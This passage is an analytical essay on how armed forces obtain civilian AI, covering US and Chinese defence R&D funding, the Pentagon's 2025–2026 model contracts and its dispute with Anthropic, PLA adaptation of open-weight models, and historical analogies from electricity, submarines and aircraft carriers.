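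In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) searched websites, news and specialist databases for military or surveillance work by 469 technology firms and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found such work for 44% of the sponsors, and about 30% of that group did not disclose it publicly. The 44% measures how many sponsors serve both civilian and military markets, not how much research passed from one to the other, since a sponsor with a single military product counts as much as a weapons manufacturer.

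### Who pays for research

In 1960 the American military paid for more than a third of all the research and development (R&D) in the world. By 2019 its share was about 3%. Sargent and Gallo (2021), in *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, a report for the US Congress, give the shares that produce this result:

| | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world R&D | 69% | 30% |
| US government's share of US R&D | 65% | 21% |
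| Defence share of US government R&D | 81% | 49% |
| US defence share of world R&D (the three multiplied) | 36% | 3.1% |

The US government's R&D spending more than doubled after inflation, but American business spending grew to more than 15 times its 1960 level, and other countries' spending also grew quickly. Sargent and Gallo attribute most of the fall in share to the growth abroad. A small part of it comes from a 2017 change to the official definition of R&D, which now leaves out some late-stage military development.

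More recent figures show the same pattern. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) estimates that the United States spent $993 billion on R&D in 2024, of which business paid for about 75% and the federal government about 19%. Defence is still the largest item in federal R&D, receiving $105.7 billion of the $199.3 billion budgeted in 2024, according to the center. The budget proposed for 2026 would cut defence R&D to $93.4 billion but raise its share from 53% to 61%, because civilian research would be cut more deeply.

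*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024. American businesses spent roughly 400 times as much on R&D of all kinds that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the business total includes drugs and cars, while the Pentagon figure may leave out AI developed inside aircraft or missile programmes. Military AI spending also nearly tripled between 2022 and 2023. But even if the $1.8 billion figure is far too low, the Pentagon would still be a minor investor compared with the companies whose chips, software and research methods it wants to use.

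### The military's part in the origin of AI

Calling AI a civilian technology leaves out much of its history. The US Department of Defense was arguably the first major investor in the field, and early work supported by its research agency, DARPA, helped train the people and define the problems that later commercial research built on. On this view, the military funded the risky early decades of AI and now buys back the results, rather than adopting a technology that companies had invented.

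The US military still funds university research. Carnegie Mellon University, one of the leading centres of AI research, gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense. Widder and colleagues searched 7,187 documents in which the department invited research proposals between 2007 and 2023. They found that calls for "basic" research, supposedly free of any particular application, often mentioned military uses. In one call for work on laser sensing, the Army suggested that the technology could help artillery find targets. The documents record what officials hoped to get, but not which projects succeeded or whether any result reached a weapon.

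The usual reply is that the flow of technology has since reversed and now runs from the civilian sector to the military. Bowne, for example, contrasts commercially funded AI with earlier military technologies. Garcia and Katirai stress the field's military roots but agree that private interests have overtaken military ones as the main force behind AI research.

The spending record strongly supports this reply about money, but the support about knowledge is weaker than it looks. Caviggioli and colleagues found more spin-on than spin-off, but their data begin in 2002. Without a comparable count from the 1960s or 1970s, they cannot show that the direction changed. Patent studies also provide little information about who funded the research. If the Pentagon funds a university laboratory and an arms maker later cites its patent, the study may count this as a transfer from the civilian sector to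 the military, even though military money supported both the laboratory and the arms maker.

Budget labels can also mislead. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, compared the wording of 17,952 Estonian research projects from 2000 to 2019 with that of papers on war and crisis. After fighting began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, the projects' wording moved closer to the vocabulary of dual-use technology but not to explicit discussion of war. Similar wording is weak evidence of purpose, and the study covers only one small country, which borders Russia. But the shift suggests that a state can steer research towards defence without moving any of it into the defence budget.

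The objection is right about where AI began and about the continuing military presence in universities, but the reply is right about who now pays for most of the work. Who pays matters more for the balance of power today, because a defence ministry that supplies a few per cent of the money can no longer expect to set the direction of the field or keep its results secret, as it could in 1960. Engineering is a partial exception, since the Pentagon remains the dominant federal funder there, according to War on the Rocks. That may matter for the parts of a military system that have no civilian customer.

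### From dependence to advantage

If armed forces depend on civilian research, a country with a strong technology industry might seem bound to gain the most. *Guns and butter*, an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, comes close to this conclusion. It takes 116,097 defence-related patents published between 2012 and 2022 and still in force, and counts the civilian patents from the same country that they cite and those that later cite them. It finds that China generates many of these links but does so inefficiently, and that the United States is well placed for a lasting advantage, above all because its defence sector can draw on an advanced civilian base.

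Caviggioli and colleagues add to this evidence for the reinforcing position. In most countries, military reuse of a civilian invention was more likely than civilian reuse to happen abroad. The United States was the clearest exception, as the country most likely to turn its own civilian research into its own military technology. Their sample contained no Chinese patents, so they could not tell whether China does the same.

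The same finding about other countries supports the levelling position, because civilian inventions often serve foreign armed forces. A count limited to links within one country would miss the American military laboratory that improved its radar recognition with images released by a Chinese group, and the South Korean team that built a defence model on Chinese weights. Patents do little to stop foreign military use, because they apply only in the countries that grant them and anyone can read them.

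A lead in citations does not amount to an advantage in war. Two air forces could cite the same civilian patents equally often even if one had a working detector in every squadron and the other had only a prototype.

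## Contracts: how the American and Chinese militaries obtain civilian AI

Contracts are more direct evidence of military use than citations, because they show what an armed force has agreed to take from a company, on what terms, and how much control the company keeps. The American record became unusually full in 2026 because of a lawsuit by journalists and a public quarrel between the Pentagon and one of its main AI suppliers. The Chinese record is thinner, and much of it comes from procurement notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes.

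### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four American developers of frontier models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years. If the others did too, the four together cost at most $400 million a year, or roughly 0.04% of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements also had an information-sharing clause that allowed the Pentagon to give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would in turn brief officials on how their models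 performed, predict what later models would do, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and join simulated crises.

A foreign army that downloads an open-weight model does not get the developer's engineers or tests built around real American missions. This exchange would therefore support the reinforcing position if it worked as planned. The papers record promises, but they do not show that any briefing improved a military system.

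Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects to another part of the deal, under which the companies forecast the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that such forecasts have been based on little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. A defence ministry that learns about AI mainly from its suppliers will find it hard to tell when they are exaggerating.

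An amendment of 27 February 2026 to OpenAI's agreement allowed the company to place engineers inside the military, including at the commands that run operations. Two other documents included a provision for OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon say these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

### GenAI.mil

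Most Pentagon staff who use these models at work do so through GenAI.mil, a secure website that opened in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. Military versions of ChatGPT and Grok became available there on 31 August 2026. All three may handle sensitive but unclassified information, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Staff typically use them for paperwork, including planning documents, supply, contracting and travel forms.

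The site had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. That is fast uptake for a service less than nine months old, even though the total does not distinguish daily users from people who tried it once. The launch was hasty, and some staff first heard of the site from a pop-up on their screens.

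*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's estimate that a paid subscription to Anthropic's model Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official had access to AI models through GenAI.mil, but could not connect other software to them, build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) or use AI inside an email inbox. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but it suggests that the Pentagon can lose more through slow integration than it gains by picking the best of several good models.

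### The quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the only AI model authorised for classified work until early 2026. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The military terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

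The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

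Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes would be grave. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would offer less protection than it seems to.

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the armed forces should decide how to fight, and that a supplier should not be able to veto their decisions. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), relations worsened after American forces used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An official said an Anthropic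 executive had asked Palantir, the software company that supplied Claude to the military, whether Claude had played a part. The court record contains a similar complaint about an unnamed operation, but it is undisputed in that record that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

Michael was also alarmed by how much the military relied on one supplier. He told Fortune that it was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders when he raised this with Hegseth.

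On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, allowing up to six months for those that depended on them, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and also forbade every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

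### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August the California district court ruled for the company on most points. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no reasonable basis for the designation under the first law.

The Pentagon's case there rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling or altering Claude during an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The judge noted that on 4 March, the day after the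 formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk and that weighing the dangers of a new technology was the Secretary's job. In April the same three judges had declined to suspend the designation, partly because they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed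 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

The claim that Anthropic might sabotage a deployed model looks weak after the government's concessions in California. The Pentagon has a better argument that does not depend on sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, says that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms, so the model would not have stopped mid-battle, but the uncertainty would have returned with each new contract and each new version. A later version could also refuse more requests, a risk the Pentagon reduces but does not eliminate by testing every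 version before using it. The judge who ruled for Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, but she found the accompanying punishment of Anthropic illegal.

### What replacement took

The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. In March, Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Palantir's Maven, which American forces use for intelligence analysis and targeting, had prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. In May the Pentagon reached agreements to use the products of seven other companies on classified networks. According to DW, they were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Some of the companies had not yet signed a formal contract, and the Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying, according to the Miami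 Herald. In June the Pentagon was still testing replacements.

On 10 September Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had already moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, as BBC News Mundo reported in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was about a month after the 180-day deadline the Pentagon had set itself in March.

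The seven months included the bombing of Iran, during which American forces continued to use Claude, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Intercept. The phase-out period allowed this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. The episode therefore tested an orderly replacement rather than a sudden loss of the only authorised model, which could have done far more harm in the first week of a war.

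The evidence on performance is poor. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He offered no measurements, and as the official who had led the fight with Anthropic, he had a strong incentive to call the change a success. The comparison may also favour ChatGPT and Grok because a deployed Claude model does not change after installation, and the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of a product it was removing. Still, no public report describes a serious loss of ability, which would be surprising if Claude had been irreplaceable.

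The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because several other American companies had models of roughly similar quality. If Anthropic had been far ahead of all of them, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms, try to compel it or make do with a worse model. Something like this may have happened with Mythos, a model that Anthropic offered for defensive cybersecurity work in April. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency started using Mythos that month, while the government was defending its ban on Anthropic in court.

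A supplier's limits bind a state only if every other company with a good enough model insists on the same ones. OpenAI says its contract rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders cannot compare these terms with the ones Anthropic wanted, because the Pentagon blacked out the amended contract's entire section on oversight.

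The Pentagon's strongest leverage over Anthropic was the prospect of the company losing every customer that also sells to the military, which would hurt more than losing a contract worth at most $200 million. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that cancellations might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it refused anyway. The California court has since ruled the wider boycott illegal, but other companies have seen what can follow a refusal. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a supply-chain risk. Companies also face pressure to refuse military work. In the spring, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to turn down classified work.

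### Military-civil fusion

China draws on civilian technology through a policy called military-civil fusion. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission to direct it, with Xi as chairman. The policy encourages military and civilian bodies to share laboratories, standards and staff, and it opens defence contracts to private firms in a market that state-owned arms makers had long dominated.

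American officials have often said that China's military-civil fusion policy forces any Chinese company to hand over whatever the PLA wants. They have some grounds for this, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Kania and Laskai, 2021) argues that this description treats a goal of the policy as if it had already been achieved. A government that could simply order companies to cooperate would have less need for a campaign to recruit them.

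The Chinese military's purchasing records give a more direct view, and two studies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University have used them. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and found that most suppliers were private technology companies rather than the large state-owned arms makers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. More than 1,500 organisations had won at least one contract, and 338 had won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these companies had been founded since 2010. State-owned defence groups and their institutes were still among the biggest individual winners.

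Fusion therefore happens in practice, at least in AI, but its extent is difficult to judge because the PLA does not publish its most secret purchases, which probably go more often to trusted state firms. Counting awards also gives a small software order the same weight as a command system. And a long list of suppliers does not prove that the PLA uses them well. The patent study *Guns and butter* found many links between China's civilian and defence sectors but judged them inefficient.

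### Llama and DeepSeek in Chinese hands

A PLA laboratory does not need a contract to use an open-weight model. In November 2024 Reuters described a paper in which six Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open model, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this against a foreign army. Within days of the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies could use Llama.

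The paper is better evidence that the group had access to civilian AI than that it built a capable system. The group fine-tuned a model with 13 billion parameters, small even at the time, on about 100,000 military dialogues, and reported that it beat some other models on the group's own tests. Public evidence does not establish that any unit put ChatBIT into service.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, the PLA had less reason to look abroad for models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would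 need 48 hours to do the same.

That last comparison is somewhat suspect, because 48 hours for 10,000 scenarios is about 17 seconds each, and no planning staff can weigh terrain, supply and enemy reactions in that time. The system may be useful for sorting quickly through rough possibilities, but its speed does not show whether its assessments were any good. A tender also records only what a unit wanted to buy, which may differ from what it received.

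### What Chinese military writers say

Chinese officers and defence scientists are often less confident than the advertisements suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), another CSET study, reviewed dozens of their journal articles from 2017 to 2022. The writers complained of poor and scarce military data, inadequate sensors, vulnerable communications, a lack of common standards and weak testing methods. Many doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat, and many thought China was behind the United States.

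The articles may overstate some of these problems, since a scientist who describes a serious gap is also making a case for funding. They also predate DeepSeek, but better models solve few of the problems on the list. An open-weight model does not supply sensor data from the South China Sea or keep a radio link working under jamming. China last fought a major war in 1979, so the PLA lacks the recent combat records that Horowitz expected to help the United States.

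The PLA also has doubts about its people. *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko, 2019) collects criticisms from the PLA's own newspapers, including the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. These criticisms are partly meant to urge officers on and may not describe the whole force. Where they are accurate, AI advice would be tempting, but an officer who cannot judge a situation would also struggle to notice when a model's assessment of it is wrong.

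### Access, leverage and dependence

American forces have better access to the most capable models and to the engineers who build them. Chinese forces can use open-weight models without permission, as can everyone else. Developers cannot take back weights they have published, so if Claude had been an open-weight model, the Pentagon could have kept using it during the Anthropic dispute without the company's agreement. The May agreements include Reflection, which gives the Pentagon a little of the same protection.

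The Chinese state probably has more leverage over its companies than the American government has over its own, but disagreements are better documented in the United States, where firms can refuse publicly and sue. No Chinese AI company is known to have done the same, which could mean that these companies are willing to work with the military, are afraid to refuse, or settle disagreements privately. They have a commercial reason to be reluctant, since work for the PLA can bring American sanctions and cut them off from foreign customers and parts.

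Both countries now have capable models of their own, even if one country's lag behind the other's, so neither depends on the other for software as the PLA partly did in the days of ChatBIT. Hardware is different. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) identified 97 AI chips in PLA purchase records, nearly all of them designed by American companies. The PLA had mostly bought these through Chinese middlemen. China has since built up its own chip industry, but Reuters still found Nvidia chips in the work of PLA-linked researchers in 2025. An American ban on sales can make such chips scarcer and more expensive, which matters much more to an army that wants to run AI in every headquarters than to a laboratory that needs a few dozen chips.

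## Historical studies: electricity, submarines and aircraft carriers

Armed forces have used deep learning for only about a decade, which is too short to show how it changes the balance of power between states. Political scientists have therefore studied how older technologies changed that balance, but they disagree about which one AI most resembles. The armed forces that gained from electricity seem to have been those with a strong civilian industry behind them, whereas success with aircraft carriers seems to have depended more on a navy's organisation than on whether it had invented them.

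### Broad, late and indirect effects

Ding and Dafoe apply the economics of general-purpose technologies to armed forces, treating each military branch like a sector of the economy. They expect such a technology to improve military effectiveness through many applications, most of which nobody foresees, rather than through one war-winning weapon. They also expect it to make factories more productive, so a country can build more and better weapons. The largest effects should come late, because armed forces first have to train people, reorganise, and develop other equipment to go with the new technology.

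Their prediction about who gains follows from where the skills are. A general-purpose technology has far more civilian uses than military ones, so most of its engineers, suppliers and technical standards belong to civilian industry. A military can buy one generator from abroad, but it can't put electrical equipment in every ship, fort and headquarters unless many people at home know how to build and repair it. Nuclear weapons are different, since a state can maintain an arsenal without being strong in every civilian use of nuclear technology.

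By the same reasoning, if a challenger had the better industry and its armed forces drew on it, the challenger should gain rather than the existing military leader.

### Death rays and searchlights

Early writers expected electricity to change war by killing people. An 1889 publication described imaginary engines that delivered electric shocks on the battlefield, and one from 1896 predicted rays of destruction. In 1911 an American magazine forecast that guns and explosives would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow by 1950.

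The rays never appeared, but armed forces gained telephones, radio, electrical firing of guns, and searchlights that protected harbours from night attack. On the dreadnought, the big-gun battleship that Britain introduced in 1906, electrical range finders and communications let officers control the heavy guns centrally and hit distant ships. During the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines.

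Electricity's effect on industry was large but is harder to isolate. American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined, and Ding and Dafoe attribute part of this output to electrified mass production. But the United States also had a larger population than either country, and its factories were not bombed.

American industry did not electrify widely until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions. In the two military applications of electricity that Ding and Dafoe traced most closely, even the early adopters did not reach widespread use until just before the First World War. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

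Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, point out, however, that armed forces tend to adopt technologies with civilian uses faster than civilians do, since one organisation can decide for everyone. The Royal Navy first ordered copper sheathing for the hulls of large warships in 1779 and had covered the whole fleet by 1786, when only 3% of British merchant ships had it. Navies also replaced sail with steam much faster than merchant fleets did. Copper sheathing is a narrow technology, but steam is a standard example of a general-purpose one. The two findings are compatible if armed forces are quick to adopt a single application once they have chosen it, but slow to discover and combine many.

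The American military also depended on an industry it did not control. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills. Before 1898, the army preferred direct current for its coastal forts, although civilian suppliers were changing to alternating current. Maintaining separate power systems became expensive, and the army eventually adopted the civilian standard. Defence ministries that now buy AI from companies whose main customers are civilians are in much the same position.

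### Britain, Russia and Tannenberg

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test their prediction about who gains. Both were great powers in 1914, and observers thought Russia's military strength was growing rapidly. But Russia's electrical industry was far behind Britain's. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. Russian firms imported high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and could not make their own when the war cut off supplies.

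The Russian military tried to compensate by sponsoring research, training scientists and subsidising manufacturers, with some success. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia had few groups of skilled workers like those who built its mines, and its forces remained poorly electrified overall.

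In August 1914 German forces crushed a Russian army at Tannenberg, in East Prussia, and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies in the battle had just 25 telephones and a few hand-operated Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the knowledge and equipment to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. George Back, a former chief signal officer in the US Army, and the historian George Thompson attributed the defeat largely to "an almost total lack of signal communication".

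A signals officer may be inclined to overrate signals, and a single battle has many causes. Tannenberg shows how weak communications could hurt Russia, but it does not measure the gap between Russia and Britain, because Russia lost the battle to Germany. British wireless and electrical fire control worked well in the war, however, and one ranking of armies' signal systems in 1914 put Britain and Russia at opposite extremes.

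### Submarines as a control

Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, and its armed forces may have been less open to new ideas. Either could explain why it lagged in electricity, even if the electrical industry played no special role. Ding and Dafoe therefore needed a control, a second technology for which Russia had the same general weaknesses but the theory predicts a smaller gap. They chose the submarine, which arrived in the same period and also changed how navies fought, but had very few civilian uses.

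Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. It had 18 before the war, and its best classes matched foreign designs. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in all, while Russian boats of the Bars class sank eight in 1916 and 1917. Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea. Russia also launched the world's first submarine minelayer, the *Krab*, in 1912. This record shows that Russia could master at least some modern weapons.

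The control has three weaknesses. First, submarines themselves depended on electricity, because they ran on batteries under water, and better batteries let them stay submerged for longer. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in their notes that one of the main shortcomings of Russian submarines came from Russia's weakness in electrification, and that Russia had relied on Germany for more powerful diesel-electric engines. The comparison is therefore partly between electricity and a machine full of electrical equipment. This fits the idea that a general-purpose technology affects everything, but it makes the submarine a poor example of a technology that does not need the electrical industry.

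A second difficulty is scale. A poor country can often gather a few hundred specialists for a prestigious project while failing to supply telephones and trained operators to a mass army. Russia's general poverty could therefore explain both its respectable submarine fleet and its badly electrified army. Ding and Dafoe would answer that this need for breadth is what distinguishes a general-purpose technology. But then general economic development may be the cause, and the electrical industry may have played no separate role. For AI, that would mean looking at a country's overall wealth and schooling as well as its AI companies.

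The comparison is also between different services, since the Russian navy operated the submarines and the army failed at Tannenberg. The navy may have been better at handling new equipment, as its success with electric mines suggests. A fairer test would compare electrical and non-electrical equipment within the same service.

The submarine evidence is enough to reject the crudest explanation, that Russia was too backward for any modern weapon. But it does not show that civilian industry, rather than some other factor, caused the electrical gap.

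### Ding's book on great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding extends the argument to three industrial revolutions, though he studies economic power and not war. He argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it or dominating one glamorous industry matters less. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of the book, gives Britain as an example. Cotton production surged there after new spinning machines appeared, but textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity. Mechanising many industries produced larger gains. Germany later led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, while American firms used computers in more of the economy.

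Ding attributes these results mainly to education that produced many competent engineers, which he considers more important than having a few brilliant scientists. On this basis, he judged the United States better placed than China to benefit from AI.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a published discussion of the book, contains several objections to it. David Kang argues that Japan failed to catch up because it had a much smaller population and avoided economic reform. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population costs a lot to support and police. He adds that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, whereas China's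 is now about 65%. Kang's objection has some force for military purposes, since a long war depends on how many shells and drones a country can make in total.

Daniel Drezner complains that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has transformed the economy. Ding answers that researchers can spot candidates earlier, for example by counting how many classes of patent mention a technology.

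### Railways, carriers and adoption capacity

In a 2019 article, Drezner expected general-purpose technologies to equalise power more than "prestige" technologies such as space programmes, which have higher fixed costs and depend more on governments. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* gives the railway as a historical example. By the mid-19th century all the European powers had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate armies quickly, and the others then reorganised to do the same. Because businesses everywhere wanted fast freight, companies built dense networks in many countries, and no state could hold a lasting lead.

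The railway supports the levelling position only in the long run, because a state can use a temporary advantage to achieve permanent results. Prussia defeated Denmark, Austria and France and united Germany under its leadership before its rivals caught up.

The disagreement is also partly about what it means for a technology to spread. The emphasis in the levelling argument is on how soon other countries can obtain it. Ding and Dafoe count a military as having adopted electricity only when it uses electricity widely, not when it owns a dynamo.

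Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity addresses how states move from owning a military innovation to using it. In this theory, adoption depends on the innovation's financial cost and the organisational change it requires. The cost depends on the price of each unit and whether a commercial market already exists. For organisational change, it especially matters whether the innovation threatens what a force sees as its main job or the standing of its leading officers. High costs favour rich states, while a need for deep reorganisation often favours newcomers, because established forces have more to lose from change.

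The aircraft carrier illustrates the organisational part. The Royal Navy, then the best in the world at using battleships, invented the carrier in 1918. British admirals at first saw it mainly as a way to launch aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies, which had less invested in the battleship, realised that the carrier could be a mobile airfield with striking power of its own, and both overtook Britain in carrier warfare.

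Carrier warfare was hard to carry out even for countries that copied the idea. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt it and failed. In 2018 China was only beginning to become competent after some twenty years of work, because a navy has to coordinate the ship, its aircraft and the rest of the fleet.

Aircraft carriers are expensive and purely military, so their history is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, but a better one to where an established force will resist it. Software that sorts drone video, as Project Maven did at first, does not threaten pilots' careers, but replacing crewed fighters with swarms of drones would. Horowitz notes that the US military declined to put the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier, into production.

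Adoption capacity also explains some of the evidence from electricity better than industrial strength does. The US Navy had a strong industry to draw on in 1899, but its own officers delayed its adoption of radio. Both theories can be right if organisation determines how early a force uses a technology well and industry determines how widely it can do so. Japan had grasped the value of carriers as early as the United States had, but in the Pacific war American industry could build far more ships and aircraft.

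### Why weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that latecomers cannot count on catching up cheaply by copying, because weapons have become so much more complex that imitation is harder than it was a century ago, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, whereas China, with far better access to foreign information, struggled to build fighters equal to America's.

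The difficulty comes from how the parts work together. In an article for War on the Rocks, the same authors explain that tiny flaws can make a whole aircraft fail or leave it open to enemy countermeasures. Their 2019 article in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, gives the example of jet engines, where a 0.1% chance of failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine. A stolen blueprint does not contain all the experience engineers gain from years of testing and correcting such an engine.

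China has since flown stealth fighters from an aircraft carrier, which suggests that complexity delays imitation more than it prevents it. It is not publicly known whether those aircraft perform as well as American ones.

Complexity protects a leader's advantage in advanced military platforms much better than its advantage in AI models. Anyone who has a model's weights can make a perfect copy, including the results of all the trial and error in training, but a combat aircraft that relies on the model still needs reliable engines, sensors and communications. Complexity offers little protection against an opponent who puts a copied model into thousands of cheap drones and accepts that some will fail.

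### How much a technological gap is worth

Biddle (2004), in *Military Power*, argues that technology and numbers explain less about victory on land than "force employment", the way an army uses what it has. Competent armies use cover, concealment and dispersion, and they combine infantry, tanks and artillery so that each protects the others. Better weapons are devastating against exposed troops but much less effective against troops who protect themselves in these ways.

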